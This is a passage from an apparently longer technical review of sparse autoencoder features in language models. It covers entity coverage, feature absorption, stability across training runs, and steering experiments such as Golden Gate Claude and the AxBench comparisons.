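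### Measuring missed references

Anthropic's researchers soon returned to sensitivity in the July 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results. They had Claude rate how relevant existing passages were to a concept, rather than writing new texts. Individual features often failed to activate on highly rated passages, which suggested that several features together cover a broad topic.

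A year later, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to test thousands of features without describing them first. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets of text that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it. Because the method doesn't use descriptions, a badly worded one can't cause a low score.

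The group applied this to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Most features did well, but 82 of 1,347 features whose automatic explanations had scored at least 0.9 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, called 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

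Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a landmarks feature could stay inactive on the Golden Gate Bridge because the bridge has its own feature. This evidently didn't happen on the token "Bridge" in Sonnet, where a landmarks feature and the bridge feature were both among the top five features.

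These averages may not apply to entity features. Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, or about once in 133,000, and few landmarks come up that often. This threshold and a requirement that features respond to shortened snippets together excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. It is still unknown whether features for rare entities are more or less sensitive than the rest.

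### How far to trust automatic labels

Nobody can read the activating texts for millions of features, so researchers search the dictionaries using labels that a language model has written. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) describe a typical process in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. They ran 1.7 million sentences through a small model, kept the 16 contexts that activated each feature most, and asked GPT-5 mini for a short description.

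A label made this way describes only a feature's strongest activations, which suits the definition of an entity feature. But if the sentences mention a landmark only five times, the other eleven contexts must be about something else, and the label may be vague or wrong. The labelling model also produces a fluent description whether or not the contexts have anything in common. For example, one label in the collection covers configuration files, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

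Short labels also fail to tell features apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found only 235 distinct labels among those that human experts had written for 722 features from two small models. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. The experts had added notes in 70 cases, and more than half of the notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "sometimes", which a system that keeps only the label would lose. Names of entities probably collide less often than grammatical terms, but a hurried labeller could still write "Golden Gate Bridge" both for the bridge feature and for the one that responds to phrases involving "Golden Gate".

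A label that fits its own examples may not hold for other texts with the same meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, using labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne selected features that were active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase and whose labels described a subject, such as "political leaders". Karne then checked whether these features were also active on the Serbian translation.

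| Version of the sentence | Share of cases in which the feature was inactive |
|---|---|
| Reworded English | 7.3% |
| Original Russian | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 34.6% |

These figures are for the deepest of the four layers tested, where the gap was widest. The ranking roughly follows how common each form is on the web. The "political leaders" feature, for instance, did not activate on a sentence about what a leader named Hu had urged developing countries to do, but only when the sentence was in Serbian Cyrillic.

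Many features responded to the same meaning in different languages, which supports the idea behind the Wikipedia check. But the results also show that a feature that responds in six languages may not respond in a seventh. The study used small dictionaries of about 16,000 features, which mostly cover broad subjects, and recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence. Karne notes that a related feature may have been active where the expected one was not.

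Researchers have begun to examine the tests of labels as well as the labels themselves. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) looks for patterns in the evaluation data that could let a scorer do well without using the explanation. *DECODE* (2026) helps experts find the stage where automatic labelling went wrong, and it treats agreement among several labelling models and metrics as a sign of reliability. But agreement can't reveal every failure. The two labelling models in Karne's study, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, wrote nearly identical labels for the feature that missed the sentence about Hu.

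## Which entities get a feature of their own

Sonnet's dictionaries have features for Iceland, Amelia Earhart and the Golden Gate Bridge, but these examples don't show how many entities lack one. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues started from lists of names and checked the dictionaries for a feature matching each name.

### Measuring coverage

The researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to. A human rater counted the name as covered if an explanation singled out the entity, or some part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman would have failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman would have barely passed.

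Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of individual streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, leaving around 13 of the 32 without one.

This figure is approximate because the method can undercount or overcount. It misses a feature that ranks sixth, or one that responds most strongly just after the name, as the California feature does. It also relies on explanations written by a model. But a feature for part of an entity is enough, so one for a single neighbourhood could count as coverage of a whole borough.

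### The frequency rule

To find out what determines whether something gets a feature, the group repeated the check for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 names in each category. They chose single words with few other common meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The counts are crude for some words. For example, they combine uses of "lead" as a metal and as a verb.

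Common names almost always had a feature, and very rare ones usually did not. The changeover came at a similar frequency in all four categories, and larger dictionaries reached rarer names. In each dictionary, a name became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features (those that are not dead):

$$p_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

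| Live features | Approximate threshold | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 970 |
| 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 370 |
| 11.7 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | 85 |

The chance of having a feature rose gradually, along an S-shaped curve, as names became more common. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided when Templeton and colleagues rescaled the name frequencies by the number of live features.

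A name that appears once in a billion tokens is about 85 times too rare for the largest Sonnet dictionary. A dictionary would need roughly a billion live features to have an even chance of covering it. If learning each concept also takes a fixed number of examples, the training text must grow in the same proportion. With 85 times as many features and training steps, the compute would grow about 7,000-fold.

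Frequency plausibly matters so much because a feature lowers the training loss only on tokens where it is active. A feature for a common concept therefore lowers the total loss more. The researchers also speculated that the rule reflects Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with $N$ live features covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of those concepts has a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

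Sonnet and its dictionaries learned from very similar text, so the frequencies don't show whether a rare name has no feature because Sonnet lacks a clear direction for it or because the dictionary missed it. The rule is also less certain for people and landmarks, because cities are the only entities among the four categories, and because texts often refer to a person or landmark by a description or a name of several words, which a search for a single word would miss.

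The Golden Gate Bridge is mentioned so rarely that Anthropic's researchers found too few passages about it in about 20 million tokens of text to test the sensitivity of its feature. In the same set of updates, Chris Olah, one of the researchers, noted that the largest dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, he estimated that the model has at least a hundred times as many concepts as the dictionary had features. He called the rare concepts a kind of "dark matter" because it may never be practical to extract them.

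### Knowledge without a feature

A model doesn't need a separate direction for everything it represents, although Olah's estimate assumes one for each coffee shop. Several broader features can jointly identify an entity. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together specify New York City. In principle, twenty features that are each on or off can distinguish about a million entities.

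A borough without its own feature could be represented by a combination of other features. For example, features for outer London, local councils and tennis tournaments might together identify Merton, which contains Wimbledon. If two boroughs activated the same features at the same strengths, any difference between them at that layer would have to be in the reconstruction error.

There is some evidence that several features can together cover one concept. The feature for popular tourist attractions was inactive throughout a passage about Angkor Wat, the temple complex in Cambodia, but another feature, for the history of tourist attractions, was active in every passage that Claude had rated as highly relevant. For the brain sciences, another feature responded near the word "brain", often where the main feature was inactive. However, the researchers could not account for every clear instance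 of a concept with a set of interpretable features, so some of Sonnet's knowledge may be missing from the dictionaries.

### Feature splitting and the map around the bridge

The size of a dictionary also affects how finely it divides entities. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has one San Francisco feature. The middle dictionary has two narrower features in its place, and the largest has eleven. This is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had described in their one-layer model. A large dictionary may therefore have no single feature for San Francisco as a whole, and changing one of the eleven might affect only part of what the model associates with the city.

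Templeton and colleagues identified related features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They then plotted the features from all three dictionaries on a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar directions close together. Features for related subjects are usually near each other on the map, as with the bridge feature's neighbours.

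The map also shows that larger dictionaries add new features as well as splitting old ones. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the bridge feature, and the smallest has nothing similar in that area.

These neighbourhoods probably reflect how Sonnet arranges related places. But the number of features in each one depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose, so it is unclear whether the individual features belong to the model or to the dictionary.

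### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can cause feature absorption even when the model's representation is simple. Suppose Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one. One means "landmark" and the other is specific to the bridge. If the dictionary has a feature for each, both are active at strength 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. Training can reduce this penalty by adding the landmark direction to the bridge feature and making the landmark feature inactive on the bridge. The combined direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$, and the reconstruction is just as good.

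Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Their main test used the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most words starting with "S" but not on "short", which had its own feature. When the researchers ablated the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. When they removed only the part of that feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, which showed that the "short" feature had been supplying the first-letter information.

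Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds released by other groups. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. The measure used probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one narrower feature clearly replaces it.

Absorption could produce misleading gaps in entity features. A feature for French places might respond to hundreds of towns but not to the Eiffel Tower, because the Eiffel Tower feature already includes the direction for France. A researcher who saw no active France feature could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the country yet. Such gaps have more chances to occur in dictionaries that cover more entities.

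In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy for this kind of gap, which they also found in dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-feature dictionary had a feature for words associated with girls and women, including the name Lily. In the 1,000-feature dictionary, the corresponding feature was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature.

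Their design trains several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. The smallest uses only the first features on the list, and each larger one adds more. Training minimises the sum of their reconstruction errors:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a general landmark feature, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature appears only in larger ones. If the landmark feature were inactive on the bridge, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct the bridge badly, so the landmark feature has to stay active. On Gemma 2 2B, the method greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. This result weakens the case that absorption is an unavoidable limit of sparse autoencoders. But according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation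 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same features.

### Are the features basic units?

If dictionaries revealed the model's own units, a big enough one should give a unique and complete list of atomic units, which can't be divided into smaller parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call such units canonical in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) and argue that sparse autoencoders don't find them.

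One test of completeness was to move features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Better reconstruction meant that the feature had added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while worse reconstruction meant that the combined dictionary was representing the same thing twice. The similarity between a feature's direction and those in the smaller dictionary predicted the outcome fairly well. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, so the smaller dictionary was missing some concepts altogether, just as the smallest Sonnet dictionary was apparently missing earthquakes.

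To test whether features are atomic, the group trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 units, on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four units. The Einstein feature broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the right feature from five options. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

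If part of the Einstein feature's direction means "German", the feature may carry a fact about Einstein as well as his identity. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest might include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German-born scientists, so the experiment shows that entity features share parts, but not that they consist entirely of those parts.

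The sparsity penalty helps explain why larger dictionaries contain such combinations. Six features can represent three colours and three shapes, but every coloured shape then activates two of them. With nine features, a dictionary can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own feature, so only one is active at a time. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. They studied only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with at most about 98,000 features, so their figures may not apply to Sonnet's much larger dictionaries.

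### Training the same dictionary again

A more direct test of uniqueness is to train a dictionary twice, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for several models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two features' encoder weights and directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. For the smaller model Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of 32,000 features, 42% were. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

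Many of the features found in only one dictionary had good explanations, so a sensible label doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another. Overlap between dictionaries rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries grew. The least frequently active features also tended to be unshared, which suggests that features for rare entities are less likely to reappear.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 with different seeds and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. The results depended heavily on the type of autoencoder.

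| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to superficial patterns, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. Even after 10 billion training tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable.

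The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. If a model uses a plane to represent several related concepts, two dictionaries may describe that plane with different sets of directions. Their features then won't match, even though both capture the plane. The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though not that it produces all of them.

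They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic explanations could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Reappearance across runs is therefore better evidence than a plausible label that a feature reflects something the model has learned. The group built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs and keeping those most likely to reappear. These dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well.

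These numbers are hard to apply to landmarks. Even the unstable GPT-2 features were active on about one token in 550 on average, whereas the threshold for the largest Sonnet dictionary is closer to one in 12 million. That dictionary's design, ReLU with an L1 penalty, favours stability, but its enormous size works against it. Templeton and colleagues describe only one dictionary of each size, so it is unknown whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature would reappear with a different seed.

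Some disagreement between dictionaries comes from how they select active features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, compared TopK dictionaries trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds. Li estimated how features in one layer influence those in the next and transferred the results from one seed to another. Much of the structure was lost, and the lost part involved features that fell just short of the cutoff for being active. When a feature's counterpart in another dictionary is inactive, it may therefore have only narrowly missed the cutoff.

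Matching features can also differ in how much the model seems to depend on them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word, since these are easy to match between dictionaries. In some families of dictionaries, ablating such a feature lastingly worsened the model's prediction of the word. In the LlamaScope family, for the same model, the word recovered to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. The difference in activation function didn't explain this, so the rest of the training method is the likely cause. Across all the models, 8.4% of the features they ablated were for proper nouns, and only 13% of these changed the word's logit by more than 0.1.

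## Steering with an entity feature: the Golden Gate Bridge model

Ablating a feature tests whether a model depends on it. Templeton and colleagues instead turned the Golden Gate Bridge feature up far beyond any level they had observed and read what the model wrote. They did this by clamping, which fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model runs.

### How clamping works

The procedure edits the residual stream at the layer that the dictionary covers. For the activation $x$ of each token, it has five steps:

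1. Encode $x$ to find how active every feature is.
2. Decode these activations into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and subtract it from $x$ to get the reconstruction error.
3. Replace the activation $f_j(x)$ of the chosen feature with a fixed value $c$, and leave the other features alone.
4. Decode the edited activations.
5. Add the reconstruction error back, and pass the result to the next layer.

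Only one term of the decoder's weighted sum changes in step 3, so step 4 gives $\hat{x} + (c - f_j(x))\,d_j$, where $d_j$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. Adding the error then gives

$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f_j(x))\,d_j + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (c - f_j(x))\,d_j$$

Because the reconstruction cancels out, clamping amounts to adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the original activation. The multiple is $c$ minus the feature's current activation, so it equals $c$ when the feature is inactive and is smaller when the text already activates it. Setting $c$ to zero ablates the feature. A negative $c$ pushes the activation the opposite way, even though the encoder never produces negative values.

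Without step 5, the later layers would run on the reconstruction alone, and a change in the output could come from what the reconstruction misses rather than from the feature. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes replacing the activation with its reconstruction as common, but avoids doing so by adding the feature's direction directly to the activation.

In the landmark example with three features and two dimensions, a text that mentions only the Eiffel Tower has the activation (1, 0), which the dictionary encodes as 0.9, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is (0.9, 0) and the error is (0.1, 0). The bridge feature has the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and a maximum activation of 0.9. Clamping the feature at ten times its maximum, or 9, changes the decoder's output to (0.9, 0) + 9 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (−3.6, 7.8). Adding the error gives about (−3.5, 7.8). The shortcut formula gives the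 same result with (1, 0) + 9 × (−0.5, 0.87).

The new activation is more than eight times as long as the old one. If a researcher encoded it again, the Eiffel Tower feature would be inactive, even though the text still mentions the tower and the researcher didn't clamp that feature. This happens because the bridge's direction points partly away from the tower's, and a push this large outweighs everything else in the activation. The effect is much weaker in a real residual stream. With a dot product of 0.01, a clamp at ten times the maximum shifts the reading on an unrelated feature by about a tenth of a typical maximum. Features for related places shift more because their directions are closer to the bridge's.

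Templeton and colleagues applied the clamp at every token of every input, including the user's question. They measured its strength as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the dictionary's training data, and usually tried values between −10 and 10. Most features had no interesting effect until the clamp exceeded the observed range. They suspected this was because a concept normally activates several related features at once, while the clamp raises only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and could repeat the same token indefinitely.

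### Golden Gate Claude

With the bridge feature set to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The transit infrastructure feature had a milder effect. At five times its maximum, Sonnet mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have. The researchers had named both features from the texts that activate them, but they tested steering on prompts where the features were inactive, so the results were a separate check on the names.

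In May 2024, the same week it published the paper, Anthropic released a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. The model, called Golden Gate Claude, was available on Anthropic's public website for 24 hours. Most replies mentioned the bridge, whether or not it was relevant. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

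Some users saved their conversations. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked for names for a pet pelican. The model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included steps to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over the "bridge/brick combination", which would stay open to pedestrians.

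Anthropic stressed that the model had no hidden instruction to pretend to be a bridge and no extra training, and called the intervention "precise" and "surgical". Those words fit the edit, which changes the activation along one direction at one layer, but its effects were much broader, as the pretzel recipe shows.

### What the replies are evidence for

The demonstration shows that steering with the feature can make Sonnet talk about the bridge. A strong push in any direction can change a model's behaviour, so steering experiments often need a comparison with a random feature. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, steering with a random feature nearly eliminated a model's refusals on both safe and unsafe prompts. A researcher who saw only that result might think the feature controls refusal. However, general disruption is a poor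 explanation for Golden Gate Claude, because disruption would not make the model keep mentioning the same landmark.

The replies mention the bridge's toll, fog, orange colour and cables, but they do not show that the feature itself contains these facts. The direction may carry only the bridge's identity, with the later layers supplying the rest. A user who types "talk about the Golden Gate Bridge" will also get replies about fog, although the prompt does not mention the weather. Once the model has written "Golden Gate Bridge" in a reply, those words also become part of its input, so some of the details could come from this text and not from the clamp.

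Steering is more informative when the model is asked a question with a checkable answer. Templeton and colleagues ran such a test on a feature that responds to functions that add numbers. They gave Sonnet a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Sonnet normally gave the correct answer, 2. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This result ties the feature's direction to a specific computation, which general talk about a landmark cannot do. Neither the paper nor the announcement of the demonstration reports a comparable test of facts about the bridge.

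The strength of the clamp also limits what we can conclude. A neuron in a later layer might respond to the bridge direction only when the feature is clamped above three times its maximum, so it would never fire on ordinary text about the bridge but would fire throughout the demonstration. Sonnet's claim to be a bridge may be an effect of this kind. The feature's normal role is presumably something else, since it is active on travel writing and encyclopedia articles, where Sonnet has no reason to describe itself as a bridge.

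Even a test at normal strength would show only that raising the feature is enough to make Sonnet talk about the bridge. Sonnet might still be able to do so without the feature, since several other features are active on the bridge's name. Testing this would require ablating the feature.

### Usable strengths and off-target effects

The bridge results were individual examples without scores. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* measured the effects of steering 29 Sonnet features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers used nine steering strengths between −20 and 20 and tested the model's general knowledge with the multiple-choice tests MMLU and PubMedQA. Accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features.

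The study did not include the bridge feature. If it measured steering strength in the same units as the original paper, the bridge feature, at ten times its maximum activation, was at twice the upper limit of the study's range. Golden Gate Claude may therefore have lost general knowledge as well as its sense of relevance. However, the range comes from 29 features about politics and bias and may not apply to a landmark feature.

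Within the usable range, the researchers measured bias with the BBQ question set and political leanings with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. Some features had the expected effects, but they also changed answers on subjects they did not seem to respond to.

| Feature turned up | Outcome measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
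| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |

The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the feature for immigration itself. The gender feature's label can also mislead. Turning the feature up raised the bias score, although it responds to discussions of gender bias and someone might expect it to make the model more careful. The researchers find and label features only by the texts that activate them, and Anthropic concluded that those texts don't reliably predict a feature's effects.

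Turning up a feature for multiple perspectives and balance unexpectedly lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on the bias questions.

These numbers are rough because the researchers estimated each result from ten sampled answers per question. They also steered the model on the user's question as well as on its reply, so it may have misread the question. In a small side experiment, plain instructions in the prompt had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of steering with the features.

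Later work confirmed the gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched for features related to personality traits by comparing sentences that describe opposite behaviour, such as extraversion and introversion. A strong association with the sentences did not guarantee a strong effect on the output, so the researchers steered with each candidate at strengths from −5 to 5 and kept only those whose effect grew steadily with strength. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "an activation regime" and "a causal axis".

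### Comparisons with prompting and simpler directions

Finding a direction by training a dictionary takes a lot of computation. It takes less to average the activations for some texts about a concept and subtract the average for some texts that are not about it. Templeton and colleagues tried this simpler method on seven concepts, none of them entities, using only one or two examples of each kind of text. It worked about as well as feature steering for two concepts, including gender bias, and failed for the other five, including secrecy and errors in code. The comparison favoured the features, because the group chose concepts for which feature steering had already worked and gave the simpler method so little data.

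Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *AxBench*, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of existing dictionaries and had a language model write 144 training examples for each, half with the concept and half without. They then steered the Gemma models towards each concept while the models followed ten unrelated instructions, such as a request for advice. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and measured performance on the rest.

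A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/r_{\text{concept}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{fluency}}}$$

A reply rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. A model that responds to every request with fluent praise of the bridge would score zero, as would one that never mentions it.

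| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for the concept (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The sparse autoencoder features ranked last of these four methods. The difference between averages also works by adding a direction to the residual stream, and it did better, so the problem with the features was the choice of direction.

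Bad labels are part of the explanation. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with the feature cannot produce the labelled concept, however well the feature works. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their labels tended to describe individual words and missed more abstract concepts. They tried to correct for this by picking the feature that best separated the training examples, but the average score fell slightly, to 0.157, so the feature that best detected a concept was evidently not the best one for producing it.

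In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that the features were better than their benchmark results suggested. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, had given their posts. A feature received the tag "baseball", for instance, if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They discarded features that were unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches for each collection of posts, and chose a separate clamping strength for each feature.

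Features chosen this way scored close to a standard form of fine-tuning on the same scale, though still below prompting. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier benchmark, because the concepts were different and the selection kept only the best matches, while the earlier benchmark required a feature for every concept on its list. Steering towards a particular landmark is similarly harder, since the dictionary may have no good feature for it.

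Jørgensen and Hansen also questioned whether it is fair to compare features with prompts, since developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. The comparison matters more for controlling a model than for learning what a feature does, because telling a model to discuss the bridge doesn't show which internal direction represents the bridge.

### The Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B

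These benchmark scores are hard to reconcile with the success of Golden Gate Claude. A later experiment was closer to the original, with the goal of making an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, talk obsessively about the Eiffel Tower. A search of existing dictionaries found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15, near the middle of the model. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

The right strength depended on the question. When a user asked the model who it was, adding 8 units of the feature's direction made it claim to be a large metal structure, while 11 units produced repetitive gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas, 8 units had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

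A systematic search over 50 prompts found that steering worked best at a strength of about half the typical length of that layer's activation vector, or roughly twice the feature's maximum activation. The usable range around that strength was narrow. Anthropic had reported a range of five to ten times the maximum for its bridge and transit examples, which would have been about 24 to 48 units here, but almost all output above 20 units was gibberish.

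Nobody has explained why Sonnet tolerated so much more. Part of the reason may be that steering strength is measured in multiples of a feature's maximum. That maximum can be a large or small share of the whole activation, depending on the feature, the dictionary and the texts used to find it. Ten times the maximum could therefore be a modest change in one model and an overwhelming one in another. Sonnet's greater size could also have helped.

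The experiment then tested the best strength on 400 prompts, with ratings like those in the benchmark. The steered model averaged 1.03 for including the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, because a reply that failed on any criterion counted as zero. An ordinary instruction to mention the tower in every reply scored 1.67.

Clamping worked better than adding a fixed amount, producing more references to the tower without harming fluency or instruction following. One possible reason, based on the formula for clamping, is that the feature is already active when the model has just written "Eiffel". A fixed addition pushes it even higher, whereas a clamp raises it only to the same level as everywhere else. Another is that the clamp overcomes features that work against the tower. The experiment tested neither explanation. The earlier benchmark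 found the reverse for Gemma, so the better method may depend on the model or the concept.

The same model had 19 apparent Eiffel Tower features across seven layers. Steering with two features, or with eight from four layers, improved fluency and instruction following a little and slightly reduced mentions of the tower. Templeton and colleagues suspected that the trouble with steering is that related features normally rise together, in which case turning up several should have helped more than it did. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed better settings, since the ratings were noisy and each extra feature added another strength to tune.

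A test on one landmark in one small model isn't enough to show whether combining features helps. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a common recent approach that weights each feature by how differently it behaves on two sets of text. These methods combine many features into a direction for a task, rather than turning up several features for the same entity. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) includes neighbouring features in the selection.

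### Predicting side effects

Researchers usually find side effects by steering a model and checking what else changed. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether side effects could be predicted before steering. For each of four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, the study took 300 features from a dictionary and added a small amount of each feature's direction at the last token of various texts.

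It measured two kinds of side effect. Stability is how consistently the feature changes the model's next-token scores from one text to another. Collateral spread is how many features in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, the change in a later feature $k$ is approximately

$$\Delta f_k \approx \alpha\, \nabla f_k(x) \cdot d_j$$

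That later feature is most sensitive to changes in $x$ along its gradient $\nabla f_k(x)$, so collateral spread is high when the steered direction overlaps with the gradients of many later features.

Several properties that take little compute to measure before steering predicted the side effects better than the feature's frequency or activation strength did. These properties include how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is and which other features tend to be active with it. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2, while in Pythia 70M the feature's direct effect on next-token scores best predicted collateral spread.

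Duan then used the predictions to choose features for new texts. In GPT-2, the features predicted to do best were more stable and less disruptive. In Pythia they were reliably more stable, in Llama they caused less collateral change, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit was partial. A researcher can apply the general procedure to a new model but has to work out which warning signs matter in that model.

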